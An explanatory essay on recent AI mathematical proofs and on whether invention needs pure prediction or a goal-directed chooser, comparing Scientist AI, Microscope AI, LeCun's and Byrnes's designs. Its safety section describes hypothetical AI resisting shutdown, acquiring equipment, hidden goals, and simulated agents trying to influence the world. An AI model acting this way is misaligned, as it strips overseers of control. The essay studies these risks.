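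In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that the quasi-Riemann proof used many things people had toyed with, but that this proof seems to have "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much of it is deep theory-building and how much is existing technique. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and Claude's explanation in words is more than a quarter of a million pages long.

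The proof's length is relevant to Byrnes's prediction that a model couldn't learn linear algebra from textbooks in its context. Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks and could build on results it had already checked and stored. Alpöge was also learning throughout those weeks. If the proof has many layers of new definitions, each needed to understand the next, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's prediction. Lean records which definitions depend on which, so researchers could count the layers. A proof that used only familiar concepts would not count against his prediction, even if it had millions of steps.

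### Factorisation and an average of two

Google DeepMind's December 2 result concerns number systems without unique factorisation. A whole number factors into primes in only one way, but among numbers of the form a + b√−5, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group of such a system is a finite collection that measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

The 5-torsion of the class group consists of the elements that return to the starting point when five copies of them are combined. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that across all systems built on the square root of a negative number, the 5-torsion has an average size of exactly 2. Its size is always 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5. If only 1 and 5 occurred, the 5-torsion would have size 5 in a quarter of the systems. They predicted the same average for 3, 7 and every other odd prime.

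People had proved the case of 3 in 1971, but for 5 they couldn't show that the average was even finite. 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) explains that the best bound, from 2000, allowed the total over systems up to size X to grow slightly faster than X^(5/4), when it should grow in proportion to X. At X = 100 million, that bound allows an average of around 100.

Cogentic, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved that the average is 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) says that the system made both the initial discovery and the later advances with guidance from Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at DeepMind and Concordia University. Pagano, the only human collaborator, also used a second mathematical agent, Aletheia 2. Whether the proof helps anyone with 7 will be a good test of whether it contains a reusable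 idea.

### Choosing what to pursue

People had posed all these conjectures long before any model worked on them, and choosing problems well saves a great deal of effort. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems to get the 372 results of October 6, according to Leech and colleagues. Someone who had known in advance which problems would produce results could have skipped more than 90% of the attempts. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, by OpenAI, reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, so the company could try every problem on a long list, which a chemist can't do when each attempt takes a year.

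Other models could also solve some of the August problems once people knew which to try. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz collects reports that two already public models proved the existence of non-sofic groups in ordinary chats. One observer concludes that the barrier is often just asking the right question. This partly supports Ruthenis, since the models could already reach the answer and a person only had to ask. But people asked because Astra had shown that the question was worth trying.

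Models now make many of the choices within a problem themselves. Claude proved that at least two thirds of the zeta function's zeros are simple and have real part 1/2, where the previous record was 5/12. Hugh Montgomery had obtained two thirds in 1973 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude's *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* explains that the new argument replaces that assumption with an inequality about matrices. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from its own logs, describes a coordinator that launched agents sixty times and at one stage started over. In starting over, the coordinator made the kind of decision Byrnes said a thinker has to learn to make, which is when to abandon a line of attack. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* describes a paper in which the agent Aletheia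 proposed the overall strategy and people worked out the details.

Some systems also propose their own conjectures. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built one to study very small computer programs called Turing machines, some of which run for so long that nobody knows whether they ever stop. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026) reports that the system looked for patterns in simulations, guessed rules that compress many steps into one, and proved the rules for 11 machines that nobody had analysed. Such a rule might be that whenever the tape holds an even number n of marks, the machine will eventually leave 3n/2. Proving the rule doesn't settle whether the machine stops. The researchers chose the subject and designed the system to find one family of patterns.

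Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents more freedom in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, so the agents could outdo experts at least where people had already defined the failure and a way to measure it. The measurement gives an agent a score to improve, as AlphaEvolve's scoring rule does.

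Models did much worse when they had to judge research without such a score. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time. Random guessing would score 60% or more on 92 pairs about 4% of the time, so even the best model may have had little judgement. Sarah Wang repeated the test that November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it, although all three were better than their predecessors at almost everything else.

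Small differences in judgement add up when there are many proposals. Suppose 16 proposals compete in a four-round knockout, and the judge has the same chance of picking the best proposal in each of its pairings. The best proposal would win the knockout 6% of the time if that chance were 50%, as with a coin toss, 13% if it were 60%, and 35% if it were 77%.

The two findings are compatible if models have learned to choose well when results come back quickly, but not when they take years. That would support Byrnes's view that such judgement comes from success and failure, because training by reward has mostly used tasks that a program can score immediately. The experts' labels may also reflect the fashions of a small field, and nobody will know which proposals were better until someone carries them out.

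### Dividing the credit

These discoveries don't settle which side is right. Pachocki can point out that OpenAI's major results began after its models got better at prediction, and Byrnes can point out that the models had also learned from reward. Both are true of every frontier system, and no one has tested the same system with one of these factors removed.

Researchers have removed the outer search from AlphaEvolve and simplified AlphaProof Nexus, but both times they kept a language model that had already been trained by both prediction and reward. A proper comparison would give the base model behind the local smoothing proof the same problem and let it make as many attempts as the same amount of computing allowed. That would be expensive. OpenAI executives told Axios that their September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, took roughly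 10,000 agents and millions of dollars (*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). A version trained only by reward might never start, because it wouldn't know any language.

Even complete results wouldn't give a unique way to divide the credit between prediction and reward. Suppose a system solves 0% of a set of problems without either kind of training, 1% with prediction alone, 0% with reward alone, and 30% with both. Adding reward last raises the score by 29 points and adding prediction last raises it by 30, so whichever is added last seems to deserve nearly all the credit. A standard compromise, from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages each one's contribution over the two orders, which gives prediction (1 + 30)/2 = 15.5 points and reward (0 + 29)/2 = 14.5. But the system in this example needs both, and a developer can't tell from the split which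 one to improve next.

The human contribution is just as hard to separate. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. Nobody has tested what Claude would do in the same six weeks without Alpöge. The timeline in Alpöge's note also begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, so another company's model contributed to the starting point. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had pursued a direction on Navier–Stokes that it learned about from his work with Alpöge.

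Outsiders need the full logs to tell which ideas a model had at once, which it reached by trial and error, and which a person gave it. Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, labelled every paragraph of one paper as human or AI and linked to the prompts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* notes that such labels still leave out who wrote the prompt and who selected the output. The large companies have published far less. Only ten of the October 6 results came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For Navier–Stokes, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the computer-checked proof doesn't match the written one, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

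## What each side would build

Nobody knows how much prediction and choice each contributed to these discoveries, but researchers have designed systems based on each view. Microscope AI, Ruthenis's standalone world-model and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI all rely on a model that only predicts. LeCun, Byrnes, and the team of David Silver and Richard Sutton would include a component that chooses what to do or think about.

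| Design | Where new ideas come from | Who chooses the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope AI | Concepts that people find inside a trained network | People |
| Standalone world-model | Concepts that people combine from a readable model | People |
| Scientist AI | Hypotheses from a generator, checked by a neutral estimator | People |
| LeCun's modular design | A search for actions with good predicted results | People set the task, and a "configurator" sets what to attend to |
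| Byrnes's brain-like design | Trial and error among thoughts | The system, guided by built-in drives |
| The "era of experience" | Trial and error in the world | People set a broad goal, and the agent chooses the rest |

### Reading a trained network

Microscope AI is an idea from Chris Olah, who studies how neural networks work internally. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in a 2019 essay on Olah's views. Developers would train a large network to predict and never let it act. People would then study its internal workings to extract what it had learned about the world, and use that knowledge themselves.

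The work on AlphaZero is probably the closest anyone has come. Researchers found chess concepts in the network and taught them to grandmasters, which shows that people can extract new concepts from a network. But AlphaZero had chosen its own games, so the work doesn't show that training on fixed data would have produced those concepts.

Ruthenis made a detailed case for reading world-models in an earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*. He argued that a mind's planner and its other parts all have to look things up in its world-model, so the world-model should store every concept in a consistent format. Anyone who worked out the format could read the whole model, instead of decoding one concept at a time.

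Language models don't seem to keep their facts in one central store. Ruthenis discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then described the tower as being there, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. He suggests that researchers may not have found the central store yet, or that models may develop one only when they become more capable. His argument also gives less reason to expect consistent formats in a pure predictor, because such a model has no separate planner that needs to look things up.

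Ruthenis acknowledges that a world-model can't grow by itself once people have separated it from the part that makes decisions. If a battery design depends on a reaction nobody has measured, people have to notice this, run the experiment and train the model again.

### A world-model written in Python

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis tries to avoid the decoding problem by having a program write the world-model in a language people can already read, such as Python. The program would look for the shortest description from which it could reconstruct all its data exactly. He expects that description to be organised around high-level concepts, because stating a shared fact once takes less space than repeating it.

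Suppose a battery pack has 100 cells, and a log records whether each cell was hot or cool at 1,000 moments. Storing every entry separately takes 100,000 bits. If the pack as a whole is hot half the time, and each cell matches the pack 90% of the time, a program can store the log in less space. It records the state of the pack at each moment, which takes 1,000 bits, and then which cells differ from it, which takes about 0.47 bits per entry, or 47,000 in total. The log shrinks to about 48,000 bits plus a few lines of Python. The program now represents the pack's temperature, a concept that nobody specified in advance.

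If Python is an awkward language for expressing the best concepts, the program can start by defining a better one. A definition that takes 10,000 bits and saves a million is worth including. A neural network with 100 million 16-bit weights, used as the definition, would take 1.6 billion bits. Ruthenis therefore expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps that people can follow.

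Short programs can be very hard to read, though. Ruthenis expects some of this difficulty and hopes practical adjustments will fix it. No program can always find the shortest description, so a real one has to approximate it. He thinks a good approximation is feasible because human brains already build models of this kind, and because translating a description into another programming language adds only a fixed amount to its length. But a limit on the added length gives little indication of how long it would take to find the description.

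One commenter was pessimistic because Shane Legg had proved that a predictor able to learn every pattern up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself. A powerful world-model will therefore be a long program, but it can still be readable if its parts are well organised.

Ruthenis divides the work into three subproblems. One of them, abstraction-learning, is finding a high-level variable, such as the pack's temperature, from the right low-level ones. He would separate information that many variables share, information that only one carries, and information that only a combination reveals. In the pack, every cell carries some information about the overall temperature, a dent affects only one cell, and calculating a resistance requires both a voltage and a current.

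He uses "truesight" to mean recognising a familiar concept in unfamiliar data. Selection pressure, for example, applies to species, companies and machine-learning models. Dataset-assembly is the step of choosing which data to compare, as in the glider example.

In September 2025, he considered the theory of abstraction-learning well developed, but he had not yet formalised truesight and had only preliminary ideas about dataset-assembly. He thought a small group might finish in three to five years. He also thought that once the plan was fully formal, AI mathematicians might do years of the remaining work in almost no time, though he wasn't counting on it. Models have since become good enough at mathematics to make this much more plausible. But they have mostly proved statements that people had already made precise, and nobody has yet made the ideas about dataset-assembly precise.

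### Scientist AI

Bengio is developing Scientist AI at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. The design he and his colleagues proposed in 2025 combines a world-model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the two components as a generator, which proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an estimator, which gives the probability that a statement is true.

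Ordinary language models learn to repeat people's mistakes, such as the belief in the ether. Scientist AI is designed to address this serious weakness. Its training data would include statements such as "this author wrote in 1900 that the ether carries light", which is true whether or not the ether exists. The system would treat "the ether carries light" as a separate statement that might explain why the author wrote it, and would estimate the probability that it is true from all the evidence, including measurements. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this contextualization.

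Keeping facts and claims apart could help a great deal with invention, because a new idea often contradicts what people have written. But the system would have to do this even in fields where its data contain almost nothing but claims. Bengio and colleagues assume it can, and say the assumption needs testing. They specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

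The estimator can answer a question immediately, or the generator can first propose a statement z that bears on it. Then

P(y | x) = P(z | x)·P(y | x, z) + P(not z | x)·P(y | x, not z),

where y is the claim in question and x is what the system already knows. Suppose someone asks whether a new electrolyte will last for 1,000 charges, and the estimator's immediate answer is 0.6. The generator proposes that the salt reacts with the electrode, and the estimator gives this a probability of 0.75. It also estimates that the electrolyte has a 0.2 chance of lasting if the salt reacts and a 0.8 chance if it doesn't. The considered answer is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

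The generator may propose anything, even misleading arguments, because the estimator evaluates each statement. Fornasiere and colleagues say the generator also directs attention to relevant features of the world. So Scientist AI contains something that chooses what to think about. If the generator learns to favour statements because they improve predictions, it is an agent whose only goal is to predict well, like a language model trained by RLP.

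Scientist AI would not choose its own experiments. A curious scientist who couldn't tell from the records whether heat raises the cells' resistance or resistance causes the heat would warm some cells to find out. Fornasiere and colleagues say that Scientist AI would have no drive to settle such a question and would average the rival explanations' predictions. If it gave each explanation a probability of 0.5, it would put the probability that a deliberately heated cell has high resistance at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

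People could still use the estimator to find out which experiment would teach them most. Bengio has suggested ranking experiments by expected information gain. Heating one cell would provide about 0.15 bits of information about which explanation is right, while watching another cell in ordinary use would provide none. The estimator can supply the probabilities for this, but people would have to decide that hot cells were worth investigating.

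Its training must also follow a strict rule, which is that nothing may reward the estimator for the effects its answers have on the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes it very unlikely to develop hidden goals. They group all possible estimators by the size of their overall error. Suppose that before training, at most a fraction R of any group is dangerous, and that training multiplies this fraction by at most C. Then

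probability that training produces a dangerous estimator ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, and the hard part is to show that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that to cause serious harm, an estimator would have to underestimate danger in many answers at once. Their example is an estimator that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. It would have to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, R could be much larger, because a single bias, such as underrating slow harms, could cause all 10,000 errors.

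LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says Scientist AI should eventually help researchers make discoveries in fields such as medicine. The 2026 papers present a design and a safety argument but report no discoveries made with Scientist AI.

### LeCun's configurator

LeCun described his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It has several modules, including a world-model of the kind that V-JEPA 2 later provided for a robot arm. A cost module scores how bad each predicted state would be, and an actor looks for the actions a₀, a₁, … that minimise

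C(s₁) + C(s₂) + …, where sₜ₊₁ = the world-model's prediction from sₜ and aₜ.

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and C is its cost. The configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand. It can direct perception and the world-model towards relevant details and change how much each type of cost counts.

Suppose a laboratory robot scores two experiments on how much material they would waste and how much uncertainty would remain afterwards, where lower scores are better. A familiar recipe scores 10 for waste and 40 for uncertainty, and an untried one scores 30 and 10. If the configurator counts only waste, the robot repeats the familiar recipe. If it counts both equally, the totals are 50 and 40, so the robot chooses the untried one.

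In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that intelligent machines must find answers by searching, and that they should search among abstract representations rather than words. For example, a chemist could specify the property she wants and have the machine look for interventions that produce it. He also describes a simple form of curiosity, acting where one's predictions are unreliable. Eight-month-old babies in high chairs throw toys on the floor again and again to watch them fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it floats.

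But something has to choose the level at which to search. We can think of a battery as atoms, as layers of material or as a box that stores energy, and the search for a better one will go differently at each level. LeCun says in the interview that deciding which level to use is "a different story". In his 2022 paper, he also left open how the configurator would learn to break a complex task into steps. The configurator is the least developed part of the design, and if Byrnes is right about hard thinking, it also has the most difficult job.

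LeCun expects people to tell AI systems what to work on for a long time, as a supervisor does with a doctoral student. He doesn't think this will limit what the systems can discover, as long as people give them plenty of freedom. In his experience, research laboratories that control their scientists too closely get only the results they expected.

### Thoughts that earn reward

Byrnes bases his design on the human brain. It includes a large world-model that learns purely from prediction errors. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he identifies this model roughly with the parts of the neocortex outside the frontal lobes. Reward doesn't train the world-model, because the model needs to be accurate. If reward reinforced welcome conclusions, a chemist who wanted her electrolyte to work might come to believe that it did.

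Another part of the system chooses thoughts as well as movements, and it does learn from reward. Built-in drives, such as hunger and curiosity in people, determine what counts as rewarding. The system keeps a thought that seems promising and drops one that doesn't. A standard way to learn how promising a thought is, called temporal-difference learning, updates its value by

new value = old value + α·(reward + γ·value of the next thought − old value),

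where α sets how fast the value changes and γ makes later benefits count for less.

Suppose comparing a separator with a cell membrane has a value of 2 and leads the chemist to a promising design with a value of 6. If α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and there is no reward yet, the value of the comparison rises to 2 + 0.1 × (5.4 − 2) = 2.34. After many such episodes, she will tend to look for analogies, even though an analogy alone has never made a battery work. Learning values this way gives the system a reason to work on part of a proof, which a reasoner that looks only one step ahead would never do.

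In this design, the system can come up with its own questions because it wants things. Designers choose its drives and training environment, but they don't directly choose what it comes to want.

### Learning from experience

Silver led the development of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data limits what AI can learn, because it doesn't contain discoveries that people haven't made yet. They want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years rather than in separate conversations.

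They also want rewards to come from measurements of the world, such as the strength of a material or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. If people instead reward actions that look sensible to them, the agent can't learn that an experiment they would have rejected works better. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

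People would set a broad goal, and their feedback would help determine which measurements to reward. The agent would choose the experiments and could develop ways of reasoning that people don't use. Silver and Sutton accept that people have fewer opportunities to step in when agents act by themselves for long periods. They add that physical experiments take time, which may limit how quickly these agents improve.

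### What is at stake for safety

If invention requires something that wants results in the world, an AI that invents will have goals, and people will have to make those goals safe. A system that wants a better battery has a reason to acquire laboratory equipment and to stop people from switching it off, since both would help it get the battery. Byrnes thinks a system built to his own design would by default be dangerously misaligned, pursuing goals its designers didn't intend. He calls proving that its world-model is safe an "infinitesimal step" towards showing that the whole system is. If prediction is enough, people could instead get the battery from a tool with no goals.

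Even a pure predictor may contain models of agents. Much of what happens in the world depends on what people want, so a good world-model has to represent people and perhaps other AIs. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern notes that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could already play the part of an agent. A commenter on Ruthenis's proposal worried that a simulated agent might realise it was in a simulation and try to influence the outside world.

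Ruthenis replied that people could leave agents out of the data, because a model of physics and biology might be enough to develop a medical treatment. He also wants his world-model to represent people through abstract summaries, which would give a simulated agent less opportunity to cause trouble. The commenter answered that agents influence nearly all recorded data, possibly even in physics.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can consider the hypothesis that a malicious agent exists without adopting that agent's goals. If the evidence supports the hypothesis, the estimated risk of harm rises and the system withholds more answers. They concede that a goal might exist in the network's weights without appearing in a stated explanation. For that case, they rely on their argument that coordinated errors are rare.

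A predictor can also come to influence the world without containing an agent. Byrnes imagines a model that learns to predict share prices while its owners secretly watch its predictions. They buy when it repeatedly predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its predictions of rises therefore come true more often than its predictions of falls, and it gradually stops predicting falls. Byrnes suggests giving the model data on what its owners do, or keeping the consequences out of its training data. In Scientist AI, the data stay fixed during each round of training, so its answers can't affect that round.

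People who think a world-model needs an agent that chooses can try to make that agent safer by limiting its choices. Scientist AI's generator chooses only thoughts, and its goal is to predict well. That might be enough to answer Byrnes's argument that hard thinking takes trial and error. But people would still read the results and act on them. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), which compares ways of building agents, points out that a system that cannot act can still shape people's beliefs and priorities, and that people may stop checking its advice.

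If a person chooses what to study, the AI doesn't need goals, but the person's goals may be dangerous. A tool that could invent a battery for anyone who asked might also invent a weapon. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to Scientist AI for this reason, and would have another copy of the system screen people's questions.

### Whether slow choosers lose

Gwern doubts that people would remain the choosers for long, because they are slow. He relies on Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a process becomes when only part of it improves:

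speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

Here f is the share of the total time that the improved part used to take, and k is how many times faster that part has become. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program needs to make a decision, even infinitely fast software would only make decisions twice as fast. Research could have the same limit. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and people spend 10 of them choosing what to try next. If machines do the other 90 hours of work 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 hours, and people account for 92% of that.

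In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human's job is now mostly to prepare openings.

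AI research has started to change in a similar way. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a research project from the first idea to a finished paper by itself. The Tokyo company Sakana AI, which developed the system with academic researchers, submitted three papers that people had selected from its output. One passed peer review in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a leading AI conference, though workshops generally accept papers more readily than the main conference does. The Anthropic agents that outdid experienced safety researchers also chose their own methods, but people had defined the problems. In both cases, the systems made most of the choices within a project, while people still selected the problems or the results.

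Developers are also moving choices from ordinary software into the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes many current agents as a trained model surrounded by a program that controls which tools the model may use, what it remembers and when it stops. As developers use rewards to train models on longer tasks, the models learn to make more of these decisions. The paper predicts that this will continue unless people resist it, and that agents will become more capable but harder to supervise.

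A slow chooser can still succeed sooner by choosing better. Models have been poor at judging proposals for safety research. Suppose a model picks ideas instantly and one in ten works, while a person spends a day on each choice and one in four works. If they test one idea at a time and each test takes an hour, the model needs 10 hours per success on average and the person needs 100. If each test takes a year, the model needs ten years and the person about four. A company could shorten the model's ten years by running tests side by side, but would have to pay for two and a half times as many tests.

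Gwern's argument is therefore strongest where testing is fast and cheap, as in much of mathematics and AI research. It is weaker for batteries, where testing is slow. If a test takes 51 weeks and a person spends one week choosing it, replacing that person with an agent that chooses instantly makes the work only 2% faster.

Gwern acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the replacement of people, but he thinks the pressure to replace them will always exist. LeCun's view that people will go on setting the tasks may be compatible with Gwern's. Setting a task takes very little time, so a company gains almost nothing by automating that choice. It could gain a lot by automating the smaller choices that follow, but people who no longer make those choices may find it hard to tell whether the investigation still serves their purpose.
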